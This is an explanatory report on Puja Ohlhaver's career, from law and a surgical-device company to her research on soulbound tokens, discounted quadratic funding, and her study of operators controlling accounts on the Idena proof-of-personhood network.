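# Puja Ohlhaver: from law to research on decentralized society and digital identity

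## Who is Puja Ohlhaver, and what did she do before Web3?

Puja Ohlhaver is an American-trained lawyer and the founder of a surgical device company who went on to research blockchains, digital identity and democracy. She is known mainly for "Decentralized Society: Finding Web3's Soul", a 2022 paper she wrote with the economist E. Glen Weyl and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. Much of her work deals with how an online community can distribute votes and money when it cannot be sure how many people control its accounts.

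Most public facts about her earlier career come from short profiles on the websites of conferences and organisations. Speakers usually supply these profiles themselves. *puja ohlhaver*, from the Ethereum developer conference Devcon, matches *Puja Ohlhaver*, from ABS, a 2024 blockchain summit in Taipei, almost word for word. Both probably come from the same text, so neither independently confirms the other. *Puja Ohlhaver*, on the site of RadicalxChange, a non-profit that Weyl founded, is a separate text with some different details. None of the three profiles dates any event in her career.

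That is no reason to distrust the basic facts, since a speaker has little to gain from inventing a law school or an employer that any former colleague could check. Dates, job titles and the size of an achievement are less certain, because a five-sentence profile can easily be vague in a flattering way. Only her device company has dated official records to check the profiles against.

### Education and legal practice

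Ohlhaver has a degree from Stanford Law School, according to RadicalxChange, which gives no year. She also studied economics, according to the cryptocurrency podcast Unchained, which interviewed her and Weyl about their paper. The podcast's notes name no university, degree or year. Economics may have been her undergraduate subject, since American law students normally finish a first degree in another field, but this is a guess.

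She then practised law. Devcon says she worked at Skadden, Arps, one of the largest corporate law firms in the United States. RadicalxChange calls her a former investment management attorney but doesn't name a firm. Skadden has an investment management practice, so both may well describe the same job, though she could have done that work elsewhere.

Investment management lawyers advise mutual funds, private funds and the companies that run them. Much of the work involves two federal statutes from 1940, the Investment Company Act and the Investment Advisers Act, which govern what a fund must disclose to investors, who must oversee it, and how its managers must handle conflicts of interest. It is unknown which clients Ohlhaver advised or for how long. State bars publish lawyers' admission dates, and hers would show roughly when her legal career began, but her profiles do not list where she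 qualified.

Ohlhaver probably worked in law before she ran the company. Devcon lists the two in that order, and by early 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was writing to her as a chief executive.

### ClearPath Surgical

Ohlhaver founded ClearPath Surgical, which Devcon describes as a women's healthcare company. Its office was in Palo Alto, California. Her profiles don't give a founding date, and the earliest known date in the company's history is 14 November 2016, when it dated its application to sell a device called the Unicare System. The application summary and the FDA's reply are in *K163214 · Clearpath Surgical, Inc. · LKF · Feb 7, 2017 · Obstetrics/Gynecology*, part of a collection of FDA records kept by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy.

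The Unicare System is a disposable uterine manipulator, a tool for laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery of the abdomen. In laparoscopy, the surgeon pumps gas into the abdomen to make room, then works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. The surgeon cannot reach in and lift the uterus out of the way by hand, so a manipulator moves it from below. The main part of the device is a rigid, curved steel tube with a bulb-shaped tip that sits inside the uterus. The surgeon tilts the uterus into position by moving the handle outside the body. A ball on a sliding sleeve stops the tip from going in too far. The surgeon can also inject fluid through the tube by attaching a syringe to a port at the far end of the handle.

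The full system has two more parts, which matter most in a hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus. During this operation, the surgeon cuts through the vaginal wall near the cervix. Without a seal, the gas escapes through the cut and the abdomen deflates. ClearPath's stabilizer slides along the tube and seals the vagina from within. A collar, available in several sizes, fits around the cervix and supports the vaginal wall so that its outline is clear. ClearPath also planned to sell the manipulator without these parts for simpler procedures, such as blocking the fallopian tubes.

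ClearPath took the route to market that most devices of moderate risk take in the United States, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The applicant does not have to prove from scratch that its device works. It has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. ClearPath chose the VCARE, a manipulator by the larger manufacturer ConMed that had won clearance in 2007, and listed the differences:

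- The tip is a solid bulb, where the VCARE has an inflatable balloon.
- The collars are interchangeable, where the VCARE has a fixed forward cup.
- The collar has a ring and string that help the surgeon to retrieve it.
- The stitch that holds the cervix attaches to the rear stabilizer instead of the forward cup.

The FDA received the application on 16 November 2016 and cleared the device on 7 February 2017. The agency addressed its clearance letter to Ohlhaver as chief executive. That letter is the best evidence for any part of her career before Web3.

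Clearance allowed ClearPath to sell the device but did not establish that patients do better with it. ClearPath ran no clinical tests. It used laboratory tests to check whether the materials were safe in contact with the body, whether the parts withstood the forces of surgery, how well fluid flowed through the tube, and whether the packaging kept everything sterile. This is a normal basis for a 510(k) application. RadicalxChange says ClearPath "seeks to improve health outcomes in minimally invasive surgery", but that is an aim, and the application contains no measurements from patients to show that the device achieves it.

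Little is recorded about the company's later history. RegDataLab's *Clearpath Surgical, Inc*, a summary of FDA data, lists this one clearance, one inspection, no recalls and no compliance actions. The absence of recalls and compliance actions is favorable, but a device that hardly anyone bought would have the same record, and neither set of records includes sales.

RadicalxChange also calls Ohlhaver an inventor. No patent under the name Ohlhaver has been found, though one may exist under another name. She may well have designed some or all of the Unicare System, but the FDA papers list her as chief executive and contact person and do not name a designer.

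### Her press articles and "digital social innovation"

Ohlhaver's Devcon and ABS profiles both list the New York Times, the Washington Post, Politico and WIRED as publications that have "featured" her writing, but include no titles, dates or subjects. No article from before her Web3 work has surfaced under her name, so it is unknown whether she published anything in those years.

The word "featured" is also vague, since it could mean an opinion piece she wrote or a reporter's article that quoted one of her papers. Her RadicalxChange profile, which lists her at the blockchain research company Flashbots, doesn't mention the press credits, perhaps because the articles came later or because the profile was kept short. Until someone finds the articles, this report can only attribute the press credits to the profiles that list them.

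RadicalxChange calls Ohlhaver an advocate of "digital social innovation", which it describes as "a path to rebooting democracy and testing regulatory innovations". Digital social innovation generally means building digital tools to meet a social need, often with the people who have that need, rather than for profit or by government decree. Testing regulatory innovations applies the same idea to rules. An experimenter would first try a rule on a small group of volunteers and watch what they do with it, whereas a legislature usually adopts a rule for everyone and finds out afterwards how it works.

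RadicalxChange gives no example of an experiment she had in mind. She doesn't explain the interest in any of these profiles, and they don't give her reasons for changing field. One guess is that the interest came from her earlier work, since fund law and medical devices are both heavily regulated.

### The ideas behind her later work

Following her later research requires some knowledge of computing and economics, starting with the blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that no single operator controls, with identical copies kept on many computers. Users send transactions, which the computers group into blocks. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, the block's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in the next block, so the other computers reject the altered copy. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses such a ledger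 for payments. Ethereum, which followed in 2015, also stores small programs that can hold money, issue tokens or count votes.

Web3 refers to online services built on blockchains. Its supporters contrast it with large platforms, where one company keeps the database and can close an account or change the terms. Web3 services record ownership on a shared ledger, and in principle users can take their assets elsewhere.

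To use any of this, a person needs a wallet, which is an account on a blockchain. Anyone can create one in seconds without giving a name. Each wallet has a private key, a long secret number that the wallet's software uses to sign each transaction. The network can check the signature without seeing the key. An ordinary wallet requires only a valid signature, so a thief who copied the key or a buyer who paid for it can sign transactions just as the wallet's creator can.

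When accounts are free and nameless, one person can use many fake ones to gain votes or rewards. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have multiple personalities. Suppose a project divides $1,000 equally among the 100 wallets that have used its service, so everyone gets $10. If one user had opened 100 extra wallets beforehand, there would be 200 claims of $5 each, and that user would collect 101 of them, or $505. The other 99 people would get half as much as before, and the ledger might not show that anyone had cheated.

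Blockchains protect their own record-keeping from this by basing influence on something expensive instead of the number of accounts. Bitcoin uses computing power, and Ethereum now uses deposits of its own currency. Ten thousand empty wallets then have no more influence than one. The drawback is that wealthier participants have more influence, and many Web3 communities have copied this approach by giving one vote to each token instead of each person. A community that would rather give one vote to each person has to find out which wallets belong to different people, which it can't do from the ledger alone.

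Mechanism design comes from economics. It is the design of rules, such as voting or funding rules, so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth v to you and the best rival bid is r. If you win, you gain v − r, whatever you bid. Bidding above v changes the outcome only when r lies between v and your bid, and then you win and overpay. Bidding below v changes it only when r lies between your bid and v, and then you lose a painting you would have gladly bought for r. Your best strategy is therefore to bid exactly v, so self-interest is enough to make bidders reveal their true values, and the painting goes to whoever values it most.

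The argument depends on each bid coming from a separate bidder. If the painting is worth $100 to you and $60 to your only rival, you should pay $60. But if the seller bids $95 from a fake account, you pay $95. Voting and funding rules have the same weakness whenever they treat each account as a person.

The last idea, plurality, is a research and political movement that seeks technology to help people cooperate across social differences without erasing them. Weyl is one of its leading figures, together with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Ohlhaver later joined a Harvard research group with the word in its name. Supporters often cite Polis, an online discussion tool used in Taiwan. Participants vote on short statements written by other participants, and the software groups them by how they voted, then highlights the statements that win support in every group. A proposal with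 60 supporters spread over two hostile camps can rank above one with 80 supporters in a single camp. Applying such a rule requires knowing something about how those 60 people relate to each other, as well as that their accounts belong to 60 different people.

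## How did she come to co-write "Decentralized Society", and what does it propose?

Ohlhaver contacted Weyl while looking for a middle ground between left-wing and right-wing politics, according to Unchained's notes for its June 2022 interview with both of them. The notes give no date or description of that middle ground. Weyl was a sensible person to approach. In *Radical Markets* (2018), he and the legal scholar Eric Posner proposed using markets, which the right tends to like, to break up the concentrated private ownership that the left tends to dislike.

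Buterin admired the book and had already worked with Weyl on papers refining its ideas and on starting RadicalxChange, according to BreakerMag's *Vitalik Buterin Hopes This Man’s Ideas Can Break America’s Political Logjam*. How Ohlhaver came to work with Buterin is unknown.

When the paper came out, Ohlhaver worked at Flashbots, a research and development organisation that deals with maximal extractable value (MEV), the extra profit available to whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block. For example, someone who sees a large pending order for a token can buy the token first, then sell it at the higher price the order causes. Flashbots tries to make this activity visible, open it to more competitors and spread the remaining profit.

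Unchained introduced her as a strategist at Flashbots, while RadicalxChange gives her title as Strategy Counsel. She had joined by May 2022, when "Decentralized Society" listed a Flashbots email address for her. She was still a strategist there in October 2022, according to *Bottom Up Building*, Devcon's listing for a workshop on the paper's ideas. Her short profile for Devcon's 2024 conference doesn't mention Flashbots, but that doesn't establish that she had left. No exact date for her arrival or departure has been found.

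### Souls and soulbound tokens

*Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) begins by arguing that blockchains are good at recording things people can sell but cannot record relationships of trust. Web3 users therefore depend on the kind of company they hoped to replace. Artists use marketplaces such as OpenSea to show that a work is theirs, online communities check social media profiles to spot fake accounts, and many people leave their private keys with an exchange.

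As a remedy, "Decentralized Society" proposes a wallet called a Soul, which holds soulbound tokens (SBTs). Each SBT records a credential, membership or commitment. The holder can't transfer it to another wallet, though the issuer may be able to revoke it. People can issue tokens to themselves, much as they write their own CVs, but a token is better evidence when another Soul issues it. For instance, a university could issue SBTs to its graduates, and an employer to its staff. "Decentralized society", or DeSoc, is the paper's name for a Web3 built on these relationships as well as on tradable assets.

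A Soul doesn't need a legal name, and one person may have several. "Decentralized Society" does not assume that a Soul stays with the same person, but Ohlhaver and her co-authors hope that the Soul's web of relationships will make it hard to sell.

One use is to show where something came from. A photographer could publish a picture from a Soul with years of tokens from newspapers and colleagues, and viewers would have more reason to trust it than an anonymous upload. "Decentralized Society" argues that this would make deepfakes easy to spot. That seems too optimistic, because the tokens show who vouches for a picture, not whether it is real. Viewers couldn't distinguish a bystander who posts real footage from a new wallet from someone who posts a fake.

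### Borrowing on reputation and recovering a lost key

Lenders in Web3 usually demand collateral worth more than the loan, since they can't pursue an anonymous borrower. Such loans don't help people who need to borrow because they have no money. With Souls, a borrower would instead show tokens for degrees, jobs and past rental contracts. The lender would then issue a token for the debt, which other lenders could see and the borrower could not move or delete. After repayment, the lender would destroy that token or replace it with proof of repayment. A borrower who switched to a new Soul to avoid repaying would have to start again with no reputation.

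That threat works only if the reputation is worth more than the debt. Someone who owes $10,000 and would lose $3,000 in future opportunities by abandoning a Soul is $7,000 better off doing so. A person with two well-regarded Souls could also default on one and keep the other. The authors expect much of the lending to happen inside communities, as at the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, where borrowers support one another's loans. This would help, but much of the security would then come from the group rather than the token.

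Tokens that can't move create another problem, because someone who loses their private key also loses their degree. Some wallets already offer "social recovery", in which the owner picks several guardians and a majority of them can replace the key. But guardians can die, fall out with the owner or conspire. Weyl and colleagues propose drawing on all of a person's communities instead. Suppose a Soul belongs to ten communities. The wallet might pick seven at random and require consent from at least one member in each of five or more. A thief would then have to fool or bribe people in at least five communities. These numbers are only an illustration, and "Decentralized Society" leaves the real ones to future experiments.

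Community recovery should also discourage people from selling their Souls, because a buyer could never be sure that the seller wouldn't go back to those communities and recover the key. This is a good argument about permanent sales, but it is weaker for a buyer who wants the account for a single vote, which may be over before the seller can recover the key.

Timing is also a problem, because recovery is safe only once a Soul has many tokens, but people won't want permanent tokens until recovery is safe. The authors suggest that issuers start with tokens they can cancel and reissue to a new wallet. Employers and churches could do this easily because they know their members, but a concert organiser could not.

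### Discounting donors who are alike

The most original part of "Decentralized Society" deals with voting and funding in decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members make decisions through programs on a blockchain. The paper proposes giving less weight to supporters whose Souls share many tokens, because they may be one person with many accounts, or different people who share a bias or are making the same mistake.

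The paper's appendix applies this to quadratic funding, a rule for matching donations that rewards many small donors more than a few large ones. The match is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations, minus the donations themselves. If four people give 1 each, the match is

(√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² − 4 = 16 − 4 = 12.

If one person gives $4, the match is (√4)² − 4 = 0. The rule favors projects with broad support because such support suggests that a project benefits many people, but a group that already cooperates can exploit it. If most citizens of a large country gave $1 each to the same cause, that cause would receive nearly all the matching money.

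To correct for this, "Decentralized Society" defines a correlation score. Person i's score with person k is the number of affiliations they share, divided by the number i has. Each donor then gets a weight. The weights are set so that a donor's own weight, plus the sum of every other donor's weight multiplied by the first donor's score with them, equals 1. People with many ties to other donors therefore get low weights.

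Suppose Ada and Ben share an employer, Chen and Dina share a university, and each of the four also belongs to one group that no other donor belongs to. Ada shares one of her two affiliations with Ben, so their score is 1/2, and the same goes for Chen and Dina. All other scores are 0. By symmetry, everyone has the same weight w, and w + w/2 = 1, so w = 2/3. Multiplying each square root by this weight gives a match of

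(4 × 2/3)² − 4 ≈ 3.1,

or about a quarter of the original 12. If all four shared one employer instead, each would have three such ties, and the weight would fall to 2/5.

| What the four donors share | Weight of each | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12 |
| One of two affiliations, in pairs | 2/3 | 3.1 |
| One of two affiliations, all four | 2/5 | −1.4 |

The last result is odd because a negative match means the project gets less than its donors gave. A fund could set a minimum of zero, but the appendix doesn't include one. The general formula also disagrees with the appendix's simple example, which counts two fully coordinated colleagues as a single donor. If they give 1 each and have no other affiliations, the match is 0 in the simple example but −1 under the general formula. "Decentralized Society" warns that its mechanism "doubtless has vulnerabilities", so it is best to treat it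 as a sketch.

They also describe "clustering", which puts the gifts of each group under one square root. This has the opposite fault, because it splits each person's gift among their groups. A lone donor who gives 1 and has two affiliations that no other donor shares gets a match of (√½ + √½)² − 1 = 1, compared with 0 under plain quadratic funding.

A third method, which Buterin had suggested in 2019, needs no soulbound tokens. It uses past donations to pay less when the same two people keep funding the same projects. Suppose the method's fixed parameter is 10. Two people who each give 1 to a single project earn it a subsidy of 20/11, or about 1.8. If they each give 1 to the same ten projects, each project's subsidy falls to 20/20, or 1. A pair's total subsidy can never exceed 20, which limits the damage from a pair of fake accounts, but an attacker can still make more pairs by opening more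 accounts.

Discounts based on tokens also give people a reason to hide what they have in common. If the four donors in the first example left their employer and university tokens off their Souls, their match would rise back from 3.1 to 12. "Decentralized Society" responds that people also want tokens, to gain influence inside a community. It concedes that it would be naive to expect these incentives to cancel out, and it suggests extra defences. For example, a state could require voters to hold a token from their county, or conference attendees could confirm each other's attendance, so that a cheat would have to bribe many people. These ideas might reduce cheating, but the paper does not claim to have solved it.

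Even honestly issued tokens may be a poor guide to whether people are acting together. Twenty nurses who support the same hospital project, for example, may agree because they know what the hospital needs. The weights are right only if shared tokens accurately measure how much people already care about each other's interests, and the paper has no data on whether they do.

### Forecasting, AI and local currencies

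"Decentralized Society" applies the same tools to forecasting. Under one rule it describes, a forecaster chooses a number X, pays X²/2, and receives X if an event happens. Someone who thinks the probability is p expects to gain pX − X²/2, which is highest when X = p, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% should choose 0.7. Organisers could then compare the forecasts with the forecasters' tokens to learn which kinds of experience are associated with accuracy.

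They also want people to have more control over the data that companies use to train AI. Groups could pool their data, use tokens to record who supplied it, and negotiate terms with several developers. The result would be many models with known origins, which the authors call "plural intelligence". They don't explain how to measure what one person's data adds to a model, although fair payment would depend on this. The paper also briefly suggests local currencies that are worth more to members of a community, a subject Ohlhaver returned to later.

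### Privacy and social credit

Public tokens could reveal a great deal about a person, and a token from a clinic, a union or a mosque might put its holder in danger. Keeping separate Souls for work and family may not help much, since an observer could link them by their tokens. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge these risks and warn that putting every token on a blockchain would expose too much for many uses. They began with public tokens because these are easier to build.

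For the longer term, "Decentralized Society" proposes "programmable privacy", under which each token would have its own rules about who may see, change or profit from the information behind it. The holder of a passport token could decide alone when to show it. Members of a health-data cooperative might have to vote before a researcher could use their records.

Cryptography offers some ways to do this. A Soul can store the data elsewhere and put only a digital fingerprint of it on the blockchain. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true, such as "I am over 18", without revealing anything else. A proof can also be designed to convince only one person. In the paper's example, Amma proves to Bob that either she holds a certain credential or she has his private key. Bob knows he didn't make the proof himself, so he believes she has the credential. If he passes the proof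 to Cuifen, she can't tell whether he made it.

Programmable privacy would work well for showing a diploma or proving an age, so it answers the objection for ordinary credentials. It fits less well with the paper's most ambitious use, the discounts for similar donors, which depend on knowing about ties that people would rather hide. A program might calculate the scores from encrypted tokens, but it can't count a friendship or a secret agreement that nobody recorded, so the objection remains open for the discounts.

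The proposal also doesn't stop people from receiving tokens they never wanted. A month after the paper appeared, the software engineer and crypto critic Molly White pointed out in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?* (2022) that an abuser could permanently attach a victim's home address or intimate photographs to the victim's wallet. The issuer can revoke a token, but that doesn't help when the issuer is the abuser. Requiring the recipient's consent would prevent this, and lenders could still record debts by asking for consent before paying out a loan.

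Another worry is that Souls could turn into a social credit system, in which a person's record decides where they can live, work or travel. "Decentralized Society" lists several such dangers, including predatory loans and automated discrimination in housing. It argues that existing credit scores are secret and centralised, whereas open tokens would at least make discrimination visible and so easier to challenge. It also argues that DeSoc only has to be "acceptably non-dystopian" and better than the alternatives.

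White considered that a very low bar. Her best argument is that criminal record checks take time and money today, so most clubs and event organisers don't bother with them. If anyone could prove a clean record in seconds, many more places might demand it, and people with convictions would be shut out of ordinary life. Zero-knowledge proofs would make this worse by making checks so quick and inexpensive. The example comes from a podcast interview with Buterin, not the paper, but it applies to the paper's tokens too. The reply in "Decentralized Society" is not enough, because making discrimination visible helps only when someone has the legal power to stop it.

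### Comparison with verifiable credentials

Soulbound tokens may also duplicate verifiable credentials, an existing World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for digital certificates that holders keep privately and show when they choose. White preferred verifiable credentials because they require consent and don't put personal data on a blockchain.

Weyl and colleagues describe the two as natural complements in the near term. They suggest using credentials for sensitive documents, and community recovery for people who lose access to their credentials. Their main criticism of credentials is that the holder alone decides what to reveal, so a borrower could show a lender ten good references and leave out ten unpaid loans.

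This is a fair point about debts and other obligations, which the holder has a motive to hide, but it does not apply to degrees, which holders are happy to show. Verifiable credentials would work for many of the paper's everyday examples, such as diplomas and work history, with less risk.

### Authorship and reception

Buterin had written about soulbound items before the joint paper, in an essay dated 26 January 2022 (Buterin, 2022, *Soul Binding*, translated copy). He took the idea from World of Warcraft, a video game in which players cannot trade certain items. There is no comparable evidence of which ideas in the joint paper came from Ohlhaver.

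The order of the authors has changed. The May 2022 text lists Weyl first. SSRN, the online archive that hosts the paper, earlier suggested citing it as Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, as a repost on the blogging site Mirror shows, but now suggests Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022). A copy on RadicalxChange's site also uses the new order, though it is still dated May 2022, and Microsoft's site keeps the earlier one. SSRN last revised its entry on 6 February 2024, but this doesn't establish when the order changed, and no explanation for the change has been found.

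Early coverage often focused on Buterin. Fortune credited the prediction to "Ethereum's co-founder" in the headline of *Your whole identity could soon live in 'Soulbound tokens' on web3* (Barrett, 2022), and White called the tokens Buterin's "brainchild".

By July 2026, the paper had 82,283 downloads and 289,547 abstract views on SSRN, which ranked it 33rd on the site. These figures measure interest in the paper, not how many people use soulbound tokens. Developers quickly took up the basic idea. In July 2022, *ERC-5192* (Daubenschütz and Anders, 2022) proposed a standard way for Ethereum software to recognise a token bound to one account. It covers only that feature, not community recovery or discounted votes.

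More recent work uses the tokens as one part of a larger identity system. In *Programmable Participatory Governance*, Montenegro (2026) designed a voting system for citizens that looks for fake accounts in the pattern of who vouches for whom, uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm age and residence, and issues soulbound credentials so that people can't buy and sell their right to vote. Montenegro tested the voting rules in computer simulations, so the work does not show how real voters would behave. The credentials would stop voters from moving a token to someone else's wallet, but voters could still sell the private key to their own wallet.

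## What did her study of proof of personhood find?

Proof of personhood systems try to give every person exactly one account. Supporters hope to use them to count each person once in online votes, pay out a universal basic income, or tell people from bots. In *Compressed to 0: The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, published two years after "Decentralized Society", Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) examined Idena, a blockchain that started in August 2019 and promised one vote and one reward per person. They found that Idena kept out bots, but that a few operators gained control of a large share of its accounts by paying real people to pass its tests.

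Mikhail Nikulin founded Idena, and Paula Berman was chief operating officer of RadicalxChange. Both held Idena's token, while Ohlhaver held none and received no payment for the paper. Nikulin had a reason to play down his network's failure, so the paper's admission of it is fairly credible. But he also had a reason to blame proof of personhood in general rather than Idena, and Ohlhaver had already proposed the kind of remedy the paper recommends. The paper's figures therefore deserve more trust than its general conclusions.

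### How Idena tested for people

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's users logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, called FLIPs. A FLIP shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story. In an example from *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025), someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Users made the puzzles from random pairs of words, and the answer most users chose counted as correct.

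The shared start time made it hard for one person to keep several accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues think a very quick solver might have managed two, or in very rare cases three, but they base this estimate on anecdotes. Users needed four sessions to reach the highest status, "human", and lost their status if they kept missing or failing sessions.

Accounts earned Idena's token by passing sessions and running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Each account was supposed to run its own node, and each node had one vote on changes to the software.

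To deter people from selling accounts, Idena locked 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the private key could withdraw the locked money, but doing so ended the account's verified status. If someone sold an account holding $50 in locked tokens for $60, they could use their copy of the key to withdraw the $50 and leave the buyer with an unverified account. Few people who knew this would buy one.

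The lock is much less effective against renting, because an operator can create an account, keep the key, and hire someone to solve the puzzles at every session. The worker never sees the key, so they can't withdraw anything.

### From hidden pools to the crisis of May 2022

Idena grew to over 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months. During that time, groups of wallets began sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never returned. Altered copies of Idena's software that hid the private key from the user also appeared. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take part.

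Idena put watermarks on the puzzles to alert these workers, but this had little effect. Expelling the known accounts would probably have led operators to open new ones. In March 2021, the community instead chose to make the pools visible through "delegation", which let many accounts share one node. Each pool had one vote, however many accounts it contained. Its operator received the members' spendable rewards and could close their accounts and take the money locked in them. Honest operators no longer needed the members' keys, which members could keep to themselves.

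Delegation also made pools cheaper to run. Suppose each account earns c for passing a session and m for its node, the worker's time costs t, and a node costs n. A pool of a accounts made a(c + m − t − n) per session before delegation and a(c + m − t) − n after it, because it then paid for only one node. If each account earned $4 in rewards, its worker cost $3 and a node cost $2, a pool of 100 accounts would have gone from losing $100 to making $98. A solo user with the same costs would still have lost $1.

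Between June 2021 and May 2022, large pools grew from 22% to 61% of accounts, while solo accounts fell from 62% to 27%. On 7 May 2022, the network looked roughly like this:

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of under 15 | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In pools of over 15 | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Large pools had thus taken most of the money but very few of the votes. The 89% solo share of votes may be too high, because it seems to include accounts whose owners weren't running a node. In mid-April the network had only about 1,400 nodes and 554 pools, so the solo share of working nodes may have been closer to 60%, which would still be a majority.

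By then, pool operators were selling their tokens as soon as they received them, which put downward pressure on the price of Idena's token. Solo users were reluctant to stay in a network that mostly paid puppeteers, and having fewer independent nodes made the network easier to attack. In May 2022, solo users voted to replace equal rewards with "sublinear identity staking", under which an account's rewards grow less than proportionally with the tokens it locks. Ohlhaver and colleagues leave the results of this change for another essay.

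### How the authors linked accounts to operators

For the period before delegation, the evidence consists of private messages, community discussions and suspicious transfers, with no systematic count. Delegation made each pool's members public. The authors then used Idena's open transaction records to examine by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that someone other than the account holder had the private keys:

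- Accounts joined or left the pool at the same moment, or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator rewards they had earned before they joined.
- The operator received the locked money when an account closed.
- The operator kept the spendable rewards and often sent them to an exchange.

All 31 pools showed the first sign, and all but two clearly showed the others. Ohlhaver and her co-authors then looked for transfers between pools and counted pools with financial ties as one entity, which left 23 entities. These made up less than 0.6% of all entities in the network but controlled at least about 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. One was the Russian operator, with five pools. Another was an Indonesian operator whose pool reached over 1,400 accounts, and nobody has identified the owner of the third.

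Shared keys are by far the most likely reason hundreds of accounts would act in sequence and send their earnings to one place. Grouping pools by their transfers is less reliable, because separate operators might do business with each other. A mistake in the grouping would change the number of entities and the share held by the top three, but not the 40%.

Ohlhaver and her co-authors did not run the same checks on small pools or solo accounts, so it is unclear how often an honest group of friends would look suspicious. But they left out 84 medium-sized pools with 21.5% of accounts, and they acknowledge that an operator could run accounts that appear to be solo. The true share of accounts under someone else's control may well have been higher than 40%.

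### Puppets or willing customers?

The paper calls this kind of control "puppeteering". A strong puppet doesn't know about the account's private key, which only the operator has. A semi-strong puppet has the key but doesn't understand its significance, and shares it with the operator. Under the paper's stricter definition, the operator must also be unaccountable to the puppet. Someone who understands the arrangement and can hold the operator to it is a client.

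Puppets and clients look the same on the ledger, so Ohlhaver and colleagues rely on other evidence to tell them apart. The Russian and Indonesian operators, who controlled about 14% of accounts, said they paid people to attend. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought it was a game. The researchers also found no advertisements for key-holding services, no lawsuits and no complaints from cheated clients, which they would expect if the holders of 40% of accounts had knowingly handed over their keys.

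This last argument is weak. Ohlhaver and her co-authors did not interview the workers or search the community's channels systematically, and a worker recruited in Indonesia might complain to a neighbor instead of posting on Idena's Discord server. There is good evidence that operators held the keys to about 40% of accounts, but much less about what the people behind those accounts understood. Some may have known what they were doing and been happy with the money. That would make the arrangement less exploitative, but the operator would still control their accounts.

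Ohlhaver and her coauthors usually put the rewards at $2 to $14 per session period, which is roughly the range from the minimum to the median. The full range from January 2020 to May 2022 was $1.60 to $98. They calculate that operators could keep about $4 to $55 per hour of a worker's time, assuming that each session took 15 minutes and that workers received typical local wages of $2.18 an hour in Russia or $0.72 in Indonesia. Elsewhere they say a session took 30 minutes, which would halve the hourly rewards. Nobody knows what the operators really paid, so the calculation shows only that they could have made a profit.

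### Why keeping out bots was not enough

*Compressed to 0* mainly argues that testing whether users are human doesn't reveal who controls them. The paper distinguishes "de jure" resistance to Sybil attacks, which means filtering out bots, from "de facto" resistance, which means preventing people from acting like bots on someone else's orders. It treats de facto resistance as the same problem as resisting collusion, because in both cases many accounts act under the same direction. Idena's lock made buying accounts unattractive, so operators bought people's time instead, which was the next cheapest option.

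Ohlhaver and her coauthors don't want to ban people from working together. Some pools were probably families or friends who shared the chores, and separating good cooperation from bad would require surveillance. They suggest voting rules should take social ties into account instead. Such rules could reward agreement between opposing groups, as Polis does, or use the correlation discounts from "Decentralized Society". They also prefer many overlapping identities, each based in a community, to a single global one.

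Idena's history gives this some support. Each pool got one vote, which crudely discounted the votes of people who acted together and left solo users able to change the rules. But operators accepted the discount because delegation saved them money and they cared more about rewards than votes. If votes had been worth more, operators could have kept their accounts out of pools and made them look like hundreds of independent people. The discounts in "Decentralized Society" have the same weakness.

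Idena never tried the rest of the remedy and instead responded to the crisis by changing the payments. The unidentified network of pools eventually died out after the switch to staking. This fits a simpler explanation that operators leave when the business stops being profitable, though the token's falling price may have driven them out anyway.

### Does the finding apply to other systems?

Evidence from one network shows that puppeteering can happen even when a test for humans works, but not how common it would be elsewhere. An operator can profit whenever control of an account is worth more than the account holder charges for turning up. Idena made this easy by paying the same reward worldwide, including in places where a few dollars was good money for half an hour's work. An account that only lets someone comment on a local newspaper's website pays nothing, so few people would rent one,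 except perhaps during an election.

Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that the problem is systemic. They cite reports of people selling accounts, allegedly for $30, on Worldcoin, which identifies users by scanning their irises. These reports suggest that many people will give up a digital identity for a small sum. But a one-time sale differs from continuing control, and the paper has no comparable data on puppeteering in other systems.

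Defenders of such systems have answers to some of these problems. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose that governments or other organisations each issue one anonymous credential per person. A website could then limit each credential to, say, three accounts. Without such a limit, they expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots. They also recommend regular re-authentication to discourage theft and transfer.

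Idena is evidence against re-authentication, because its users had to prove themselves every few weeks and operators paid them to keep doing it. The argument for limits is stronger. Adler and colleagues want only to reduce the scale of deception, and Idena did force an operator who wanted 500 accounts to find roughly 500 people, which is much harder than starting 500 copies of a program. That may be enough to protect a discussion forum from spam, but it is not enough for an election that 500 votes could decide.

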